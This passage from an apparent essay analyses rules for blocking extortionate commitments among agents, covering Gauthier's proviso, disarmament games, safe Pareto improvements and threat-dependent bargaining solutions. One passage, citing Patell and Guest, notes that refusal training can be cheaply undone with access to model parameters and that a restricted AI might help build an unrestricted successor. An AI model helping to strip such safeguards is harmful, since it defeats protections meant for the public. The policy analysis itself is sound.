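Rule 2 can block cooperation. If the Prisoner's Dilemma represents an exchange of goods, and defecting means sending nothing, Rule 2 allows the promise to copy, because a first mover that sends nothing gets 1 with or without a partner. Now suppose the players share a lake and defecting means polluting it. A first mover that polluted the lake would get 5 if nobody else were there, but only 1 if the second mover copied it, so Rule 2 blocks the promise. Without the promise, both players pollute and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have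 gotten with it.

The baseline is also hard to define. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, ask how long the other person's absence should last. If it means that the person never existed, parents could treat their children very badly without making them worse off, because the children would not exist without them. If the absence is momentary, anyone who loses a contest for some object is worse off because of the winner, and ordinary competition starts to look like aggression.

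Their second objection concerns two slave owners, one slightly less cruel than the other. If the less cruel owner were absent, the other would own his slaves and treat them worse, so by Gauthier's measure the less cruel owner doesn't worsen their situation. Similarly, if each of two extorters would target Bob as soon as the other left, each could threaten him with as much harm as the other would have done, and both would pass Rule 2. One remedy is to calculate the absence baseline as if everyone else kept the rule. Bob's baseline is then his whole $10,000, so both extorters would fail Rule 2.

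Hubin and Lambeth also object to measuring harm by people's preferences. They imagine two farmers in a valley, McDonald and McDougal, who both want to be the better farmer. McDonald is more skilled and enjoys outdoing McDougal, who would rather have the valley to himself than be outdone. McDonald therefore breaks the proviso by farming well, and McDougal can demand compensation. Gauthier avoids such cases by assuming that people take no interest in one another's interests, but Hubin and Lambeth reply that rational people often care about their relative position. A commitment mechanism would have the same trouble if someone trained an agent to hate losing. It would do better to count only effects on the agent's own money, data and computing power, even though this would miss some real harms.

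### Retaliation and deterrence

Hubin and Lambeth's most damaging objection is that the proviso forbids punishment. Suppose you punish someone who wronged you, and this deters other people from attacking you. The wrongdoer would have been better off if you did not exist. You may also be better off than if the wrongdoer did not exist, because you could not have shown that you retaliate if you had no one to punish. You have therefore bettered yourself by worsening someone else's situation, which the proviso forbids. A bounty hunter who brings in a fugitive for a fee breaks the proviso in the same way. Hubin and Lambeth suggest that the proviso could describe a world in which everyone obeys it, but then it gives no guidance on what to do once someone breaks it.

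Rule 3 fills this gap, but it needs a definition of a breach. The only breach Rule 1 defines is a forbidden commitment. It doesn't cover ordinary attacks because it compares a commitment with an uncommitted response, and a thief who just takes the coin has neither committed to anything nor responded to anyone. To respond to thefts and other attacks, the mechanism needs either a way to determine what the victim would have had if the attacker had not been there or a record of who owns what.

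If the first mover pollutes the lake and the second mover does not, the second mover gets 0, which is less than the 3 it would have on its own. This is a breach, so the second mover may respond. The first mover gets 5 by polluting instead of the 3 it would have got by keeping the lake clean, a gain of 2. If the second mover always polluted in return, the first mover's payoff would fall to 1, a larger reduction than Rule 3 allows. The second mover may instead commit to polluting in return half of the time, which brings the first mover's average payoff down to exactly 3. The first mover then gains nothing by polluting but also loses nothing, so in practice the limit on the response would have to be slightly higher.

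Gauthier's proviso has no such limit. In one formulation, it lets people make others worse off whenever this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Hubin and Lambeth object that this would allow someone to do enormous harm to escape a trivial loss.

Extortion makes the limit harder to calculate because it has to be based on what Alice could expect to gain by making the threat. When Bob refuses and she presses her button, she loses $500 and gains nothing, so a limit based only on that occasion would not let him retaliate at all. If Bob refuses a third of the time, Alice's expected gain is $500, and she faces retaliation only when he refuses. Bob must then cost her $1,500 each time to cancel her gain. His button destroys $2,000 of her money, so Rule 3 would make him reduce the damage to $1,500. If he refuses only 10% of the time, he would have to cost her $8,500, which is more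 than his button can destroy. Targets that usually give in therefore need to threaten much heavier retaliation than targets that usually resist.

The same arithmetic applies when wrongdoers often escape notice. A commenter on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* points out that if a community catches few of its thieves, it has to punish those it catches for more than one theft. A thief who gains $100 and has a one in four chance of being caught would have to lose $400 if caught. This penalty is fair to thieves on average but hard on the one who gets caught, and a mistaken accusation costs an innocent agent $400 instead of $100.

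The essay itself starts from the victim, advising people to look for ways to repair the harm and prevent more of it, and to make the person responsible pay some or all of the costs. Lawyers distinguish restitution, which takes back what a wrongdoer gained, from damages, which cover what the victim lost. If Alice has destroyed Bob's $10,000, taking away her gain would fall far short of repaying him. Rule 3 could allow for this by capping value-destroying retaliation at the breaker's gain, while letting the victim collect up to its full loss in money. Payments waste much less than buttons do, but they work only if the breaker has something to pay with.

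With these limits, Rule 3 would settle the two variants of the letters of last resort. A letter that orders retaliation only after an attack, and only within the limit, is not a breach. Rule 3 would therefore block an enemy's order to its submarines to strike if Britain writes such a letter, because the order threatens harm when Britain has committed no breach. It would also block a British threat to strike first if the enemy refuses to give up retaliation.

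However, nuclear deterrence in practice exceeds this limit. A country that destroys its attacker's cities takes away far more than the attacker gained, and submarines can't easily do anything milder. If the rule allows such a letter, it doesn't really limit retaliation, and it also allows the automated courthouse gun. If it blocks the letter, a country that follows the rule has no last-resort deterrent against a country that doesn't. A mechanism for trading agents can mostly avoid this choice, because it can hold deposits in advance and size them to the gains at stake.

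### Danielson's programmed players

The philosopher Peter Danielson explored whether programs could enforce moral constraints on one another without an outside mechanism. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built "moral robots" and pitted them against amoral ones in a tournament of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. He wrote the players in the programming language Prolog, and they could read one another's strategies before they moved (Philipps 1994, *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*).

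Gauthier proposed a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson asked why it should not exploit unconditional cooperators, since they would cooperate anyway. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. Gauthier called this player a moral monster. Danielson replied that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, which in turn sustains the exploiters. Philipps compares the reciprocal cooperator to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and thinks the reasoning becomes plainly unacceptable when applied to real people.

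Rule 1 allows the reciprocal cooperator, even though it exploits players that always cooperate. An uncommitted agent would exploit them too, so the program leaves them no worse off than the baseline. This kind of rule stops agents from creating new dangers for others, but it doesn't require them to treat naive players well.

Threats matter more in Chicken. Philipps observes that a promise is the best way to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in Chicken it is a threat. Say that both players get 3 if both yield, that a player who yields to one who insists gets 2 while the other gets 4, and that both get 1 if neither yields. Philipps describes four types of player:

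| Type | Against a player that yields | Against a player that insists | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Yields | Yields | Allowed |
| Bully | Insists | Yields | Allowed |
| Righteous | Yields | Insists | Blocked |
| Tough | Insists | Insists | Blocked |

Rule 1 blocks the Tough player, which commits to insisting whatever its opponent does. It also blocks the Righteous player, whose commitment would lead a sensible opponent to yield and give both players 3. It allows the Bully, whose strategy is the best response to whatever the other player does. An opponent that moves first can then insist and get 4, so Rule 1 protects the first mover, as it does in the ultimatum game.

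Under Rule 2, the verdict depends on what the players are doing. Philipps gives the example of two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. The dike will hold if at least one of them reinforces it, and each would prefer that the other did the work. This is also a game of Chicken, but a farmer defects by doing nothing, whereas a driver defects by driving at someone. A farmer who commits never to work on the dike leaves his neighbour no worse off than if the farmer weren't there. Rule 2 therefore allows his commitment and blocks the driver's.

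Programs that punish aggression also face a free-rider problem. Gauthier hoped that agents would deter exploitation by turning down any deal that gave them less than a fair share. Koons reports an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman that each agent would rather leave this to others. Koons's version is another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents get 2 each if both turn down unfair deals and 1 each if both accept them. If only one accepts them, it gets 3, because it has more partners to trade with, and the other gets 0.

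Koons's solution is for agents to refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, with anyone who deals with such agents, and so on without end. An agent that accepts unfair terms then loses its fair-minded partners, so if enough others refuse, it does best to refuse too. Danielson's reciprocal cooperation corresponds to the first step in this series. Koons thinks one step is not enough, because agents that refuse unfair deals but don't shun those who accept them can still leave part of the enforcement to others. But agents that apply the full series would refuse to trade with many harmless partners, and would need to know a great deal about who trades with whom. A shared mechanism that rejects forbidden commitments from the start avoids most of these problems.

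### Consent and hold-outs

Rule 4 doesn't need a baseline or a payoff table. It blocks both threats and allows the promise to copy. But it also lets attackers veto their victims' plans to retaliate, and lets an agent who proposes a 9:1 split veto the other agent's refusal.

It can also block commitments that would leave everyone better off after compensation. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* discusses a person who could gain $100,000 by costing someone else $20,000. The two could agree on compensation of $20,000 plus half of the remaining $80,000, or $60,000 in all. If the loss instead falls on ten people, at $2,000 each, and each has a veto and demands $15,000 to give it up, the demands total $150,000. That is more than the whole gain, so the project doesn't go ahead. The holdouts use the veto much as Alice uses her button, except that they threaten to withhold a gain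 rather than to destroy something.

The essay accepts that asking for consent fails when people hold out for too much. It suggests a social norm that lets people impose some reversible losses on others without asking, as long as they compensate them and share the surplus fairly. People could then no longer block an action by withholding consent, but somebody would have to decide what is fair.

Koons describes a different limit, which Gauthier adopted in later papers. Nobody may claim so much that the others would do better by making an agreement without them. This works well for limiting the claims of someone who wants to join a venture, because the others can go ahead alone. It does little to limit the claims of people who live next to a noisy data centre, since the operator can't exclude them from the noise.

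Rule 4 also requires a list of who is affected. According to the essay, Bob shouldn't owe Alice anything just because she dislikes his haircut. A commenter thinks a business similarly wouldn't owe a rival anything for winning its customers with better service. If the rival's consent were necessary, no buyer could sign an exclusive contract with a new supplier. But if the list includes only those who sign, it leaves out the miners who lose their fees when users collude. Rules 1 and 2 require the same choice about whom to include when a commitment affects anyone besides the target.

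Finally, consent does little to protect an agent if someone has extorted it. If agent 1 can threaten agent 2 outside the mechanism, it can also demand that agent 2 approve the program inside it.

### Combining the two baselines

Rule 1 wrongly blocks the refusal of an unfair split, and Rule 2 wrongly blocks the promise to keep the lake clean, but each rule allows the commitment that the other blocks. A less restrictive rule would block commitments only if they left the target below both baselines. For every action a, T(a, c(a)) would have to be at least the smaller of T(a, b(a)) and N(a), with Rule 3's exception for breaches.

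This combined rule still blocks agent 1's program, because agent 2 would have kept its coin whether agent 1 was uncommitted or absent. It stops Column from flooding Row's field but lets Column refuse to buy Row's part. It allows the promise to copy in both the lake and trade examples, and it lets a responder reject a 9:1 split. It is the closest to minimal of the rules considered here.

But the combined rule gives up Rule 1's guarantee. A responder could commit to refusing anything less than $9 of the $10, and a proposer that gave in would be much worse off than if the responder had made no commitment. The rule does not specify how the parties should share the gains from a deal. It also lets an agent that would do harm anyway charge for stopping, as the factory does when clean production really costs more.

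The combined rule's result still depends on when the supposed absence begins. Elhauge's supplier threatens to withhold a part that it would otherwise deliver at the agreed price, so its threat falls below the response baseline. If the supplier had vanished this morning, the buyer would also have no part, so the threat would pass on the absence baseline and the combined rule would allow it. If the supplier had never been there, the buyer would have ordered from someone else, so the combined rule would block the threat. Starting the absence before the contract gives the better answer, and a mechanism that records contracts could do this.

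A ledger can show when two agents signed a contract, but not who may use the lake or whether the $10 belonged to the proposer. Somebody has to settle such questions before the rule can apply. Lehning similarly criticizes Gauthier for offering a theory about agreement but assigning people their rights before they agree to anything. Lehning would have the parties agree first on what each starts with, and then on how to share what they gain by cooperating.

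## Agreeing to remove destructive options before bargaining

Most of the rules considered so far compare a commitment with a baseline, which somebody has to settle first. The parties could instead give up their most harmful options and then bargain over everything else. If agent 1 in the coin game can no longer trigger annihilation, it has nothing to threaten agent 2 with, so nobody needs to decide whether its program is extortion.

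Agreeing to remove destructive options before bargaining works only if the parties are willing to give them up. An agent that disarms before the others may invite an attack, and the weapon it could use for extortion may also deter attackers.

### Disarmament games

Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, let two players take turns removing actions from their own lists before a game starts. A removed action is gone for good. When a player declines to remove anything, the disarming ends and they play whatever game is left. Their main example adds a third action, Painful, to the Prisoner's Dilemma:

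| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, so without disarmament both get 1. If they can disarm in turn, they can reach mutual cooperation in two steps:

1. Row gives up Defect. Column would still defect, and Row's best reply would now be Painful, so stopping here would give both players 0.5.
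2. Column gives up Defect. Cooperating is now best for both, and both get 3.

Column takes the second step because 3 is better than 0.5. Row can foresee this, so it takes the first.

Neither player ever uses Painful, but the plan depends on it. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row gave up Defect, it could only cooperate, and Column would defect and get 4. Row therefore needs to keep Painful until Column has disarmed. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) describes a similar pattern in earlier economic models where players can restrict their own actions. The players could bind themselves to a single action, but they typically keep several so they can credibly threaten anyone who deviates.

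A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Deng and Conitzer prove that a sequence of removals can be part of an equilibrium if and only if, at every step, the player whose turn it is expects the final outcome to give it at least its current security level.

Checking a proposed sequence this way is quick, but finding one can be very hard. With only two turns, each player must remove everything at once, so there is only one sequence to check. With three turns, deciding whether disarmament can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses a puzzle about networks, where half of the points must be chosen so that every link touches at least one of them. Deng and Conitzer build a game where the first player has an action for each point. If the first player keeps too few of these actions, the second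 player can profit by refusing to disarm, and if the first player keeps too many, it will later do better by refusing to disarm itself. The players can reach the target outcome only if the first player finds a solution to the puzzle. The problem remains NP-complete with unlimited turns.

### Disarming by degrees

Players can escape the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma without a Painful action if they can give up Defect gradually, by capping the probability with which they may defect. Suppose the payoffs are the same as above, without Painful. If Row caps its probability at p and Column then stops disarming and defects, Column's expected payoff is p + 4(1 − p). This is 4 if Row has given up defecting, but only 2.5 if Row's cap is one half. In the second case, Column would rather lower its own cap than defect, as long as it expects to end up with nearly 3.

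Whoever should take the last step has no reason to, so the other player has no reason to take the step before, and so on back to the start. Deng and Conitzer solve this by ending the disarming at random, with some small probability after each step, so that nobody ever knows a step is the last. If that probability is 10%, the players will keep going as long as each new cap is at least about 37% of the old one.

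A cap on the probability of an action could be physical. For example, an agent might make itself unable to take the action on cloudy days, or the probability could represent the share of its resources that it devotes to the action.

With such caps, Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. For any payoffs that the game can produce and that give both players more than their security levels, some sequence of removals leads to an equilibrium that gives each player at least that much. The exact sequence may be infinitely long, but the players can get close in a reasonable number of steps.

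The theorem also covers some agreements that leave one player worse off. In the earlier two-by-two game between Row and Column, both get 2 without any commitments. Row can guarantee itself only 1.5, by tossing a fair coin between top and bottom, while Column can guarantee itself 2. The theorem therefore covers an agreement that gives Row 1.6 and Column 2.4. Row accepts it because Column would punish a refusal by sometimes playing right, which would hurt Column as well. Backward induction would rule out this threat as not credible, but the theorem uses ordinary Nash equilibrium, which allows it. A disarmament process can thus enable extortion unless something limits the punishments.

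### Giving up weapons instead of actions

In practice, disarming usually means giving up a weapon, which rules out every plan that uses it. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) describes a game in which players 0 and 1 each have two resources, x and y. Using x raises its owner's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. Using y also lowers the other player's payoff by 2 but gives its owner nothing. Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both to use only x, which leaves each with a payoff of −1.

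They can both get 0 if player 0 gives up x, player 1 then gives up x and y, and player 0 finally gives up y. If player 1 refused to disarm after the first step, player 0 could use y against it, and player 1 would get at most −1.

Banning y first would leave both players stuck at −1, even though y only hurts the other player. Without y, neither player would give up x, because the other would then keep its own x. A non-aggression rule that began by banning purely destructive tools would therefore prevent these players from disarming any further.

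If x is divisible, they can manage without y by taking turns to give up half of what they have left. These are the payoffs if the disarming stops at each point:

| Stage | Player 0 gets | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Before disarming | −1 | −1 |
| Player 0 gives up half | −1.5 | 0 |
| Player 1 gives up half | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player 0 halves again | −0.75 | 0 |
| Player 1 halves again | −0.25 | −0.25 |

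Player 1 never gets more than 0 by stopping, and both players' payoffs approach 0 if they continue. The players again need a coin to hide which step is last.

Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for divisible resources with any number of players, including a version that allows only credible punishments. In that version, a player's floor is the payoff it can guarantee against an opponent that will not hurt itself. By the same standard, Row could insist on 2 in the two-by-two game, because playing right hurts Column. This floor is close to the response baseline in Rule 1, so a mechanism that used disarmament to prevent extortion would still need something like that rule.

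There is always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms, but Deng and Conitzer think it is reasonable to expect players to choose a better one if they can find it. They leave open what happens if players can re-arm or cannot fully observe each other's disarmament. Both problems are serious for software, because an agent can publicly delete a program while secretly keeping a copy.

### Commitments that others can check by watching

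A folk theorem shows that players can reach many outcomes, but they still have to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that agreement can be impossible if the players disagree about what would happen without it. If each driver in a game of chicken expects the other to swerve, no agreement will look like an improvement to both.

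In the earlier paper *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for agreements that would leave every player at least as well off as without the agreement, however they would otherwise have played. They consider only commitments that others can verify by watching the game. Courts or reputation could enforce these, and nobody would need to inspect an agent's goals or reasoning.

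The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that players never take an action if another is better for them whatever the others do, so removing such actions does not change how they play. The second is that players behave the same way in two games that have the same structure, with each player's payoffs rescaled.

Disarmament is one type of commitment. Suppose player 1 is always tempted to exploit player 2, so player 2 always takes defensive measures. If player 1 visibly gives up the tempting actions, player 2 can stop defending itself, and both may gain. Player 1 therefore has a selfish reason to disarm even if player 2 gives up nothing. But deciding whether a game has any disarmament that is certain to help is NP-complete, even if only one player can disarm.

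A second type uses a token game, in which players write down moves that have no effect by themselves and have agreed in advance what each combination will make them do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement:

| First country, second country | Ordinary game | Token game |
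|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The countries can also claim the whole seaway, including each other's established waters. Normally neither does, because doing so alone would provoke international outrage. If both claim it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, a higher total than in any outcome of the ordinary game. So if the token moves are navy and announce, the countries carry out a lottery with a two-thirds chance of 8 for the first country and −1 for the second, and a one-third chance of the reverse, for averages of 5 and 2. If both write "navy", they fight half of the time and otherwise settle for joint control, for an average of −4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this case, but their argument requires −4.

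Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the incentives are the same. By the second assumption, the countries will therefore make the same choices as before. Whatever they choose, neither country loses by the agreement. When the players may use lotteries, a computer can quickly determine whether a game allows such an improvement.

However, a token game leaves the balance of power unchanged, so the country that would have backed down still does. A player that would have extorted the other still will, but a failed threat will do less damage.

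In the third type, players credibly reveal what they would have done and commit to a different action that depends on it. If all players can do this, they can improve on any outcome that leaves room for improvement. Credibly revealing one's default action is a strong requirement, though someone known to follow a recommendation that has not yet come out might meet it. An AI agent whose program others can run might meet it more often.

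Allowing payments between players greatly increases how often token games can help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested this on random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they let players shift the gains from one to the other.

### Peace first, trade later

The pseudonymous writer StrivingForLegibility proposes making such agreements in layers. Agents first agree to rule out the worst kinds of conflict, much as the Geneva Conventions do, and then negotiate a peace agreement. The peace agreement limits what each side may do without dictating everything it does. It becomes the baseline for later negotiations, so any trade agreement must improve on peace rather than on war.

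Agents would reserve some trade for those who had joined the earlier agreements. This protects members from, for example, selling iron to raiders who will forge it into weapons to use against them. It also gives outsiders a reason to join. To make joining easier, an agent could accept any of several peace agreements, just as a web browser and a server choose an encryption method that both support. The prerequisites must not be circular, or none of the agreements involved could take effect first.

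*To Boldly Code*, a short story by the same writer, imagines two programs negotiating a single agreement. AliceBot and BobBot can read each other's code, and each simulates the negotiation before acting. BobBot will keep its side of the agreement only if AliceBot has provided all the relevant information, will keep its own side, and has accepted terms that are fair by Bob's standard. Alice's standard of fairness is slightly different, so the programs give up about 4% of the possible gains.

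An agent can tolerate losing 4% of a trade but may not be able to tolerate a 4% chance of war. StrivingForLegibility therefore suggests that an agent might accept a somewhat unfair peace and recover its losses through better terms in later trade. This could work if the other side needs the trade. Otherwise, the unfair peace becomes the baseline for later bargaining.

StrivingForLegibility prefers "conditional nonviolence" to unconditional nonviolence, because agents that are visibly willing to fight aggressors may never have to. The combined rule from the previous section would usually allow members to refuse to trade with outsiders, since this would leave the outsiders no worse off than if the members did not exist. Members could use force against outsiders only under the exception for breaches. StrivingForLegibility's version of peace forbids only "unethically" initiating violence, and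 StrivingForLegibility concedes that much depends on this word. The layers leave open the question of who counts as an aggressor.

### Agents that learn to make agreements

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and colleagues tested whether self-interested agents can learn by trial and error to make binding commitments. In every round, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed and decides whether to accept the whole plan. The environment enforces the plan if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they all act freely.

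During training, each agent considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to accept. Some versions also penalize an agent for proposing a plan that would leave anyone worse off than they would be if agents acted independently. This penalty resembles the response baseline, but it influences what agents learn to propose without forbidding anything.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could make commitments learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. When they reached no agreement, they always defected. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. Agents with a mediator that tried to maximize everyone's total payoff did better, but not as well as those with commitments.

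In another game, no single-round deal would benefit both agents. If one took the aggressive action and the other did not, the aggressor got 2 and the other got −1. If both did the same thing, both got 0. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. In a game about contributing to a common pool, groups of up to ten agents accepted the joint plan over 99% of the time when training included the penalty.

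The agents also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while their partner defected, but to accept the reverse, so they would exploit a naive partner.

No agent in the reported games had a separate weapon, such as Alice's button, that was useful only for hurting others. We therefore can't tell from the results whether an agent would learn to get better deals by behaving more destructively after a refusal. Requiring consent would not prevent this, because agents act freely whenever they fail to agree.

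### Options with peaceful uses

Alice loses nothing useful by giving up a button that only destroys money, but many harmful options also have good uses. In the two-by-two game, Column could end its threat to Row by giving up the option to play right. This is a good solution if playing right means flooding Row's field, but if it means declining to buy Row's part, Column has given up its freedom to refuse a bad deal.

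Destructive options are especially hard to remove from general-purpose AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One possibility is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make such a threat difficult or impossible. Developers could try to remove dangerous capabilities from their systems or make the systems refuse dangerous requests. But dangerous capabilities may emerge as systems become more capable in general, and even a system that cannot design weapons might do research that others can use to build them. Blocking all such research would also block much beneficial science.

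Rivals would have to verify that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee, but warn that this would be very hard to achieve and could lock in bad principles along with good ones.

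A designer can sometimes remove the harmful use of a tool and keep the peaceful one. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a space-based defence that would fire only at huge clusters of missiles, so it could stop a first strike but not start one. A much simpler example, for trading agents, is a program that can release a deposit only to its owner or to the victim of a proven breach.

### Exposure halfway through

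Disarming in turn leaves a player exposed. In the example with x and y, player 0 gives up x first. If player 1 refuses to continue and uses its own x, player 0 gets −2 instead of the −1 it started with. If player 1 also uses y, which doesn't reduce its own payoff, player 0 gets −4. The plan is an equilibrium because player 1 would not gain by refusing, but that doesn't protect player 0 if player 1 is malicious or has made a mistake. Halving x instead of giving it up entirely limits the first loss to 0.5, and later steps risk less.

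Some options cannot be given up piece by piece, so both sides would do better to disarm at the same moment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let each player give up an action on condition that the other does the same. A smart contract could carry out this exchange in one step if it controlled both options, as it might with deposits or access keys, but it could not dismantle a missile or confirm that nobody had copied a file. Two agents that disarm together are more exposed to any third agent that has kept its weapons, which is a reason to include everyone who could attack or to keep some means of defence.

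### A strong party with no reason to start

Column and Alice both expect to gain from their threats, so neither has any reason to give up the ability to make them. The folk theorems don't help, because they cover only outcomes that give each player more than it can guarantee itself. Alice can already keep her $10,000 by doing nothing, and an agreement that only stopped the extortion would give her no more than that.

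One reason for a strong party to give up its ability to dominate, according to Patell and Guest, is that doing so could stop a fearful rival from attacking while it still can. This reason holds only as long as the rival can do serious damage, so it may not apply to agents that are already far stronger than everyone else.

A strong party that intends to show restraint may have trouble proving it. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would make the same sacrifices to look peaceful and break its word later. It could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it turned aggressive, but the assets would have to be worth more than domination. Its leaders or their aims may also change. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether it would use it.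 Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

Layered agreements offer a strong agent another incentive to disarm, since others may refuse to trade with it until it does. This works on an agent that depends on its partners' goods or data, but one that can make what it needs, or take it by force, would lose little by staying out of the agreement.

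## Division and refusal rules that leave threats unrewarded

A strong agent such as Alice may never agree to give up her button, but the button matters less if she gains nothing from it. Other agents could ensure this without banning or dismantling anything, either by dividing the gains from cooperation with a formula that ignores buttons or by refusing unfair demands often enough that making them gives no advantage. The standard formulas for dividing gains reward whoever can make the most damaging threat.

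### How standard solutions reward threats

Nash took the disagreement point as given in his 1950 theory of bargaining, but let the players choose it in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the 1953 model as a two-stage game. Each player first commits to a threat to carry out if the talks fail, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. The players then divide the gains from agreement, starting from that point.

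If the players can pay each other, they choose the outcome with the largest total, s, and split the gain equally. Suppose carrying out the threats would leave them with d₁ and d₂. Player 1 then gets d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂), which simplifies to ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂). Only the difference between d₁ and d₂ matters, so a player can gain by threatening an action that would hurt both players, as long as it would hurt the other player more.

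Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give this example, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without commitments, player 1 plays top and player 2 plays left, for payoffs of 1 and 5. In Nash's model, player 1 threatens to play bottom, which would reduce the difference between their payoffs to zero. They then split the total of 6 equally, so player 2 pays 2 to player 1 to avoid a move that would leave player 1 with nothing. The payment would fall to 1.5 if playing bottom against left lowered player 1's payoff by another 1.

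Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that several rival theories give Nash's answer when two players can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai derive this answer by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs, so they want the largest total. In the competitive part, each player gets half of its payoff minus the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus the player's equilibrium payoff in the competitive part.

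In their example, two hot-dog vendors earn $3 and $1 per customer. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport, and vendors in the same place split them equally. Left to themselves, both vendors go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor moved to the airport, they would earn $600 and $80, or $680 in all. The cooperative part gives each vendor half of this, $340. The competitive part moves $100 from the second vendor to the first, for final payoffs of $440 and $240. The first vendor therefore pays the second $160 to move.

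This seems a sensible way to share a market, but the same formula also pays Alice for her button. She and Bob have $10,000 each, and her threat earns her half of the difference between what it would cost him and what it would cost her:

| Weapons | Harm to Bob | Harm to Alice | Bob pays Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alice has a weaker button | $2,000 | $500 | $750 |
| Alice has her usual button | $10,000 | $500 | $4,750 |
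| Bob has his button too | $11,000 | $2,500 | $4,250 |

Bob's button saves him $500 even if nobody presses anything, so both of them have a reason to acquire weapons. But under this formula, Column gains nothing from its threat in the two-by-two game, because carrying it out would hurt Column as much as Row.

With more than two players, Kohlberg and Neyman's version of the value averages the threats each possible group could make against everyone else. They use it to estimate how much officials could collect in bribes. An official who must approve or reject a large number of equally valuable projects together gets about a quarter of their total value. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% between them. If either official's approval is enough, their combined share is only about 8%, because each can undercut the other's threat.

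Nash's formula can describe the outcome of bargaining even if nobody adopts it. Abreu and Pearce model two players who bargain while playing a repeated game and who can sign binding contracts. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy. As this chance approaches zero, a player can secure almost all of its share under Nash's theory by imitating a stubborn type that demands that share and carries out Nash's recommended threat until the other side gives in. Contracts matter to this result because they assure the other side of what it will get by conceding. Agents with a good commitment mechanism might therefore reward threats unless something pushes them towards another rule.

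A different rule could reduce spending on weapons. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model agents who can buy guns to improve their position before they bargain. Anbarci and colleagues find that when the agents are alike, everyone does best under the rule that gives the least weight to the threat point. A later study, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that Nash's bargaining solution always leads to some arming, while some other rules can support complete disarmament if the gains from trade are large enough. If the gains are small, agents arm under every rule the study considers.

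### Which assumption to drop

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks for a replacement for the CoCo value, the only division that satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking assumptions. Any replacement has to break one of these, and Diffractor rejects the assumption that more options never lower a player's share. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does better than one who can be asked to swerve some of the time.

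Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, defend the assumption with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get nothing. The CoCo value gives them 3 each, so whoever doesn't water pays the other 2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would still rather water the lawn than let it die, so the first could refuse to pay and keep the full 5. If a rule allowed this, both neighbours would want to break their sprinklers first. The CoCo value still gives them 3 each, because it takes account of the threat not to water by the neighbour whose sprinkler works. Kalai and Kalai concede that this payment would seem unfair if that neighbour owned the lawn and the other just liked looking at it.

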